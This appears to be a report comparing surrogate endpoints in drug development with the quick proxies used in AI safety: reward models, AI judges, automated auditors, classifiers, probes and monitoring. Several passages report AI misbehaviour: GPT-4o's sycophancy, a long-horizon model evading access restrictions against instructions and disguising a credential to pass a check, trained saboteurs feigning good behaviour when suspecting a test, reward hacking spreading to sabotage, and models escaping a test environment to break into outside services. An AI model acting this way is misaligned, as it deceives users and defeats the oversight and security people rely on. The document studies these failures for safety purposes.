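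In their model, each candidate has a true quality, *R*, and a test score, *Y*. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the correlation between them measures how well the test predicts. A candidate passes if its score is at least *y*, and it is a good drug if its quality is at least *q*. The share of passing candidates that are good is

P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *q*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

A company can raise this share by setting a higher pass mark, but it then has to test more candidates for each one that passes, about 1,000 if it accepts only the top thousandth. Scannell and Bosley looked at cases where one candidate in 100, or one in 100,000, is good. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, testing more candidates barely helped.

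A simpler version of the problem is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a company tests *N* candidates and develops the one with the highest score. Measure score and quality in standard deviations above the average, and let *r* be the correlation between them. A candidate's expected quality is then *r* times its score, so the winner's expected quality is

*r* × *E*(*N*),

where *E*(*N*) is the expected highest value among *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

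| Candidates tested | Winner's expected score | Expected quality, *r* = 0.3 | Expected quality, *r* = 0.4 | Expected quality, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 2.27 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 3.07 |

Testing 10 candidates with a test that has a correlation of 0.7 gives an expected quality of 1.08, compared with 0.97 for testing 1,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.3. The better test is therefore the better choice on the same budget even if it costs 100 times as much per candidate. Starting from 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, raising the correlation to 0.4 helps almost as much as testing 100 times as many candidates.

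A manager who saw only the scores would prefer the worse programme. The winner among 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24, more than twice that of the winner among ten, but its expected quality is lower.

The number of candidates still matters if only an exceptional one will do. Ten candidates have only about a 10 percent chance of including one from the top 1 percent, however accurate the test used to choose among them.

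Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A company using one test that has a correlation of 0.9 with quality has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. If it instead uses three tests in a row that each have a correlation of 0.6 with quality and with one another, it has to screen 70, and a smaller share of those that pass are good. Adding a second test can make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first and is only weakly related to the real outcome.

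Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies neglect the quality of their tests because managers can easily count candidates but have "an educated guess at best" about how well a test predicts. They also suspect that good tests fall out of use because they lead to good treatments, and research then moves on to diseases for which only poor tests exist. This could explain part of the rise in costs, but their model shows only that it is possible, since they had no historical measurements of how well the tests predicted.

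### Where a surrogate is worth the risk

Surrogates can make neglected projects feasible, as they seem to have done for slow blood cancers and cancer prevention. Budish and colleagues add that a valid surrogate benefits the public both by leading companies to take on more long projects and by getting the resulting drugs to patients sooner. With a poor surrogate, the extra research may go to drugs that don't help, or that kill people, as flecainide and encainide did.

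The time a surrogate saves also varies by disease. Among heart attack survivors, deaths were common enough for the arrhythmia trial to produce a clear result after an average of 10 months, so using extra heartbeats as a surrogate could save little time. In early breast cancer, the surrogate saves about seven years, but to validate it, researchers needed several trials that had followed patients until many of them died. Surrogates therefore take longest to validate in the slowest diseases, where they would save the most time.

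## Which quick tests stand in for slow ones in AI safety, and how well do they predict?

AI developers use proxies as widely as drug regulators do, from the score that guides a model's training to the last checks before release. Drug regulators can check theirs against decades of longer trials, but AI proxies have had much less follow-up. Most of the evidence on how well they predict comes from a small number of experiments and from failures that developers described afterwards.

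### Scores in place of human judgement

Preference training began with people comparing pairs of answers. People can't judge every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The reward model then scores as many answers as training requires.

Developers have since replaced many of the human comparisons too. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model judge which answers were less harmful, using human-written principles, but still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a comparison cost $0.06 from an AI model and $0.67 from a person, excluding the cost of training the people or setting up the AI.

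The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls AI feedback a default method and gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are the reverse. Bias is the more serious problem in a large dataset, because random errors tend to cancel out and a shared bias doesn't. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue.

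Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimises a language model too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large reward model replaced the human labellers. The team trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the small ones, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score, which counted as the true score, rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

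In the simplest version, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let *d* measure how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the KL divergence). The true score then followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first and β how quickly the damage builds up. The score peaks at *d* = α / 2β and is back where it started at *d* = α / β. A developer that goes twice as far as the best point therefore loses the whole gain.

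This is worse than in the drug-screening example, where testing more candidates always raised the winner's expected quality at least slightly. The errors there were random, and Gao and colleagues point out that random errors of that kind can't make the true score fall. The true score probably falls here because optimisation finds kinds of answers that the reward model consistently overrates.

Extra human judgement postpones the decline, but it gets expensive quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

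√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence, or *d*². They tested the part about *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak score. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm.

If we ignore the constants, doubling the useful amount of optimisation means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000. At the 2023 prices, human comparisons would cost about $241,000 instead of $400. The same 360,000 comparisons would cost about $22,000 with AI, which shows why developers use it. But both studies of overoptimisation also used a model in place of people, so neither measured directly how far human ratings would fall.

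### When an AI judge marks the answers

In a newer method, an AI judge marks each answer against a written checklist, or rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a cheap judge to train a model this way on medical questions. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also marked the model's answers on a separate medical test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers kept rising, to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

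Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the checklist at each step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one trick. The omissions barely changed the best score the model reached, so they mainly protect a developer that trains for too long.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious test for choosing a judge, how often it agrees with a better one, gave little warning of how the judge would perform during training. On answers written before training, a cheap judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, and a more expensive judge agreed on 92 percent of both. At each check during training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. With the cheap judge,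 the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. With the more expensive judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Even the better judge couldn't make up for gaps in the checklist. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A developer could fix the problems caused by a cheap judge by paying for a better one, but to fix this problem it would have to find out what the checklist had left out.

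### User ratings in place of long-term benefit

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

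The update generally did well on automated tests before release, including tests of behaviour. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

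OpenAI chose to release an update with good metrics even though a few testers had a bad feeling about it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

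*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. To measure long-term benefit, OpenAI would have had to follow users for much longer than an A/B test usually lasts. The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because it overlapped with the model's training. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to get good ratings.

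The expert testers' impressions predicted the problem better than the numbers did. That doesn't show that such impressions are usually right, since we don't hear about updates that made testers uneasy and then caused no trouble. Still, OpenAI decided to give them more weight. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial for some updates, in which volunteers could give feedback before release. The extra trial and a stronger veto for human testers both lengthen the cycle, which OpenAI accepted in return for better evidence.

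### Written questions in place of studies with people

Developers often use written questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Leading models have outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but a novice with a model's advice still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a model's help improves novices' performance.

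The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

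Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, though this could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

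The team had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks seem to have overstated how much the models would help beginners. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave the models a photograph of their work. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

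But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 90 percent would take more than 400 people in each group. The participants had already spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

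Slow tests, unlike quick ones, also take so long that the models change before the results are out. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial's eight weeks were over, and the results came out six months after the last session. A developer can use a trial like this to check whether its benchmarks are roughly right, but not to decide whether to release a model next month.

The benchmarks erred towards caution here. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the tests overstated the danger, those developers may have spent money on protection they didn't yet need. A test that understated the danger would leave the public exposed. The trial doesn't show which way other safety benchmarks err.

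### Short tests in place of long use

AI agents can now work for hours or days, but many tests end much sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model designed for very long tasks, it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, although the benchmark it was working on called for publishing them. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its outside access, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they reached these restrictions. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past an automatic check that had blocked its use. OpenAI notes that individual steps can look acceptable even when the whole sequence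 isn't.

How well short tests stand in for long ones depends on whether the risk changes during a task. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious unwanted action at each step. A 100-step test has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, compared with 63 percent for a 10,000-step task. If the chance per step stayed constant, a developer could run 100 short tests and have the same 63 percent chance of seeing the problem. But it probably changes. The model in the first case got around the restrictions only after an hour of trying, and OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Tests shorter than an hour can't reveal a failure that appears only after the first hour, however many a developer runs.

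OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

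The replay is a quick test built from failures OpenAI already knew about, and the company gives no counts. The limited release was more informative because it exposed the model to real work for as long as the work took. It also had few enough users that OpenAI could stop it.

### AI auditors in place of human investigators

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for harmful tendencies without knowing what they will find, which takes a lot of researchers' time. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses other models to do much of the work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating any software tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. The first demonstration covered 14 models and 111 situations. Anthropic says that trying a new idea takes only minutes of hands-on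 work. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, checked how well AI judges agree with people by scoring 40 conversations by hand for how strongly the model showed a given behaviour. The best AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and the next best had 0.75. The agreement may be lower elsewhere, because the team had adjusted the instructions after seeing those two judges' mistakes. They also produced tests of four behaviours for 16 models in a few days, with about 19,200 conversations. A person would need 1,600 hours to read them at five minutes each.

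Finding out what is wrong with a model is harder than scoring a conversation. To measure how well auditors do it, researchers train models to have a known fault and see whether an auditor can find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested three kinds of automated auditor this way in 2025. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to admit to these when asked. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones.

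| Task | Source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models with and without a named behaviour | Gupta and colleagues | 9 of 10 behaviours |
| Build a working test for a named behaviour | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 88% of attempts |
| Bring out unnamed behaviours for a person to review | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Discover a hidden goal, one auditor | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 13% of attempts |
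| Discover a hidden goal, many auditors combined | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 42% of attempts |
| Discover a hidden behaviour by conversation | Sheshadri and colleagues | about 37% |
| Discover a hidden behaviour with the best tools | Sheshadri and colleagues | over 50% |
| Identify saboteurs, AI auditor alone | Treutlein and colleagues | 1 of 3 |
| Identify saboteurs, AI auditor and a person | Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 |

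The automated auditors did well when told what to look for, and much worse when they had to work it out themselves. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because some faults were far more obvious than others and because Sheshadri and colleagues allowed their auditor up to ten guesses about each model.

In the sabotage study, a little human review greatly improved an automated audit. The AI auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, and the judge model flagged the sabotage in almost every conversation where it occurred. But the overall summary left these findings out for two of the three saboteurs, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models, which also behaved erratically at times. A researcher read the conversations with the most worrying scores and, within two hours, correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues don't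 give the audit's cost in dollars. They also warn that their saboteurs didn't try to hide, so a more careful one might have escaped both the AI auditor and the researcher.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that as models get better at telling tests from real use, dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

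Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks of a certain kind but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 2 percent. If the next version recognises 95 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent. The model will appear four times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. A second type of test would help only if the model didn't recognise it.

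Actual audits show signs of this. In the first Petri comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. But it often raised the possibility that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its score harder to compare with others. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained considered in its written reasoning whether a suspicious request was a test. It noted that refusing might earn it trust that it could use for sabotage later, and then refused. If the auditors had been unable to read its reasoning, they would have seen only the refusal, which looked like good behaviour.

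Researchers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced changes for this purpose and added 70 new situations. Later work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* measures how easily an audit can be told from real use, and tries giving the auditor resources from real deployments. A quick test is likely to take more work if it must be realistic enough that a model can't recognise it as a test. Limited release to real users, as in OpenAI's case, largely avoids this problem because the tasks are real.

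### What cheap tests do well

Quick tests are the only practical way to look for rare failures. If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a person who reads 50 has about a 5 percent chance of seeing a failure. An automated auditor that runs 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure, although the judge still has to detect it.

Automated tests are also easier to repeat. An AI auditor can search for a model's hidden goal many times from the same starting point, but a human investigator who has found the goal already knows the answer on a second attempt. Repeated runs let researchers measure whether a new tool helps the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each version of their auditor 16 times on every model and found that some tools that revealed clear evidence by themselves didn't help the auditor, which a single run would probably not have shown.

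Developers can also replace a quick test when it stops being useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found the leading models' scores bunched closely together on 29. A team that can build a new test in days can replace such benchmarks sooner than one that needs months.

Fixes that developers find with quick tests sometimes also work on other tests and models. Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures by repeatedly trying changes and measuring them on benchmarks. Claude found a fix for each without reducing the models' abilities. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't had access to, on Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit one benchmark, but these further tests were quick too.

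A developer can also use cheap and expensive tests together during training. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the cheap judge marked answers at every step and the expensive one only at every twentieth. If the expensive judge costs 20 times as much per answer and marks the same number of answers each time, the two judges cost about the same over the whole run. For about twice the cost of using the cheap judge alone, a developer could have seen that the model was getting worse after step 240 and gone back to the earlier version.

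## Which safety measures have developers adopted, and at what cost?

AI developers have published some of the costs of their safety measures and some of their reasons for adopting them, so we can compare the two. If iteration cost shapes adoption, we would expect developers to mostly use measures they can revise quickly, and some to name speed as a reason.

### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the easiest measure to follow over time because the company has published their cost more than once. One filter reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Sharma and colleagues required the filters to resist attacks that work on a wide range of dangerous questions, to be cheap, and to rarely block harmless requests. The team also had to be able to adapt them quickly to new threats, so a short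 development cycle was a goal from the start.

In automated tests, a model with the filters refused over 95 percent of attempted attacks, compared with 14 percent without them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38 percent of real requests and required 23.7 percent more computing power. Sharma and colleagues considered this practical.

Anthropic deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its safety policy requires stronger protection unless the company can show that a model is well below a certain level of ability, and it hadn't yet been able to show this for Opus 4. Anthropic described the extra computing cost as moderate, so a fall in cost didn't trigger the decision. It did, however, expect to fix new weaknesses rapidly by retraining the filters.

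Cunningham and colleagues then brought the running cost down in stages. The table compares their newer designs with the older pair of filters.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious conversations | 27.8% | 0.036% |
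| Detector inside the model first, filter for suspicious conversations | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the last system would add about 0.8 percent, close to the figure of roughly 1 percent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But that figure is for Claude Opus 4, and the company tried the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to use. The same filter adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model, perhaps 5 percent if that model costs a fifth as much to run.

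Most of the fall in refusals seems to have come before the new design. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests, but the older filters in this comparison refused only 0.073 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system, a harsher assessment than their colleagues had given a year earlier. This suggests that the compute needed to run the filters limited their use. The paper is weaker evidence that Anthropic adopted the version that needs less compute, because the December 2025 trial was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations without blocking any.

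Anthropic used filters more widely in 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the safeguards also covered areas such as cybersecurity, and a less capable model answered the requests they caught. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) justifies the wider use by citing the new model's abilities and doesn't mention cheaper filtering. The safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and planned to reduce how often they caught harmless requests later.

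Anthropic revised its safeguards within weeks. On 1 July, 22 days after the launch, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier stopped over 99 percent of attempts to use an attack technique that had prompted US export controls. By 7 August Anthropic had also cut the blocks on biology questions by about 85 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

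A short revision cycle let Anthropic launch with overly strict filters and improve them afterwards. The drop from 23.7 to 1 percent is in the cost of running the filters, so it isn't evidence of this advantage.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

The detector inside the model is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own calculation. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful.

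Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word) for an example model with 27 billion parameters. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Developers often use a probe to decide which conversations a more accurate filter should check. If the probe costs *C*₁, the filter costs *C*₂, and the probe passes on a fraction *f* of conversations, the average cost is

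*C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives illustrative figures in which a probe uses 0.1 percent as much computing as the main model and a large filter uses 25 percent. In Anthropic's December trial, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. If the large filter checked only that share, the two together would use 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5 percent.

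Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect attempted cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe that passed uncertain cases to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse in real time as it launched Claude Opus 4.6.

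Low running cost is the main published reason for using probes, but iteration cost is another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered training the main model itself to detect harmful requests. They decided against it because it could have side effects on the model's performance, would make the model harder to patch, and would complicate an already complex training process. A team can retrain a probe without changing the main model.

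At Google, training probes on very long texts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained them on shorter texts and changed the probe's design so that it would also work on long ones. They point out that the higher cost would also have applied to their automated search for better designs, which has to train many probes. This is unusually direct evidence that iteration cost shaped a safety measure, but the cost affected how Google built its probes, not whether it used them. Google chose to monitor requests because training a model to refuse harmful ones isn't yet robust enough.

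Probes also have less obvious requirements, including extra hardware and labelled training data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe at Reflection AI for a 501-billion-parameter model. It slowed the model's output by only 0.6 percent but ran on an additional chip. If the model otherwise used eight chips, that would be 12.5 percent more hardware. The team also needed over a million labelled passages to train the probe. In their tests, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text.

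A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about probes that a developer leaves unchanged while updating the underlying model. If each update requires retraining and retesting the probe, the probe creates recurring development work even though running it takes almost no compute.

### Training on written rules

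Developers also use written rules to train the main model. In the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the rules and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI model compares answers to judge which are less harmful, and Anthropic uses these comparisons for reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used versions of this method to train Claude since Claude's first release in 2023.

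The 2022 paper that introduced Constitutional AI gives shorter iteration time as one reason for the method, because a developer can change what it wants from a model without collecting new human labels. The paper's other reasons are to help people supervise AI at a larger scale, to make the model less evasive, and to make the rules behind its behaviour easier to inspect. AI comparisons cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but the time saved may matter more, since a developer that relied on people would have to instruct them again and wait for their judgements every time it changed a rule.

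OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models in December 2024. The developer shows a model the relevant safety rules and has it reason about them before answering. A second model grades the results against the rules, and the developer trains on the good ones with the rules removed from the prompt. The model learns to recall and apply the rules by itself, and nobody has to write example answers by hand. In later tests, the method greatly reduced deceptive behaviour in reasoning models but did not eliminate it, and part of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested.

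This measure fits the hypothesis best of those covered here. A slow and expensive step became quick and cheap, developers adopted the new method, and Anthropic's researchers named shorter rounds as a reason. It is an imperfect test because AI labels also differ from human labels in quality. Each round also still needs a training run and an evaluation, so generated data shortens only part of the cycle.

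### Training prompts that limit the spread of bad behaviour

During reinforcement learning, models sometimes learn to reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task properly. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to do this on the company's real coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sometimes sabotaging code for safety research.

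One remedy was to change a few words in the training prompts to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model kept reward hacking but misbehaved far less elsewhere, probably because it no longer learned to associate reward hacking with bad behavior in general. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and Anthropic said it had started using it to train Claude.

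*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared inoculation prompting with a more laborious alternative, which was to train a model beforehand on synthetic documents so that it would believe reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express this belief, even in debates and under adversarial prompting, but this didn't protect it from wider misbehaviour. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to reward hack. Here the simpler measure was also more effective, so a developer would have good reason to choose it even if both took equally long to test.

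Editing the prompt takes minutes, but the developer then has to run reinforcement learning for hours or even weeks to see whether the edit worked. After training, the measure costs nothing to run.

Developers may also need to test more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it appears only in certain contexts. If inoculation prompting has this problem, a developer that ran only its usual tests would overestimate how well the technique works.

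### OpenAI's pause and its new monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a measure with a high running cost and also delayed some of its most important training. The month before, models that it was testing for offensive cyber skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also broke into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use the internet. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether to resume it.

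At a security conference in early August, OpenAI staff said that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. Such a model could, for instance, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI paused any internal work with it that didn't meet the new security requirements.

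OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Probes check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong after one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects them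 to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The company hasn't disclosed how much of its computing power it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored half, the overhead would be 10 percent of its total computing power, and if it monitored a tenth, 2 percent. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

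The slowdown had other costs. OpenAI says that the security work was very expensive and delayed its research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. In remarks quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

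OpenAI expanded monitoring after its view of the danger changed. Nothing suggests that monitoring had become cheaper in those few weeks, so a fall in cost can't explain the expansion. How much the break-in contributed is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. According to Forlini, the company's policy had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. The discovery about Astra might therefore have led to a pause even without the break-in. In the same month, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down.

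The monitoring's 20 percent overhead is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem, because OpenAI could extend the monitoring within weeks and apply it to models it had already pretrained. A new approach to pretraining would not have helped with the models it was worried about that month. The pause is harder to explain by iteration cost, because it lengthened the iteration cycle for the company's most advanced work. OpenAI also began to apply its alignment training at more stages of reinforcement learning, a change that takes longer to test than a monitor does.

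### How well the cases fit the hypothesis

Developers have published few cycle times for these measures, so some entries in the table are estimates based on the stage at which the measure acts.

| Measure | Cycle time | Running cost | Main trigger for adoption | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Days to weeks | 23.7% at first, later about 1% | Growing abilities of the models | Partly |
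| Probes | Probably days, repeated when the model changes | About 0.1% without a second filter | Need for cheap monitoring | Partly |
| Training on written rules | One round of post-training | Little or none | Faster and cheaper labelling, among other aims | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | One reinforcement learning run | None | Good results in an experiment | Unclear |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Weeks | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | Break-in and a possible Critical rating | Only in its short cycle |
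| OpenAI's training pause | At least two weeks of delay | None | Break-in and a possible Critical rating | No |

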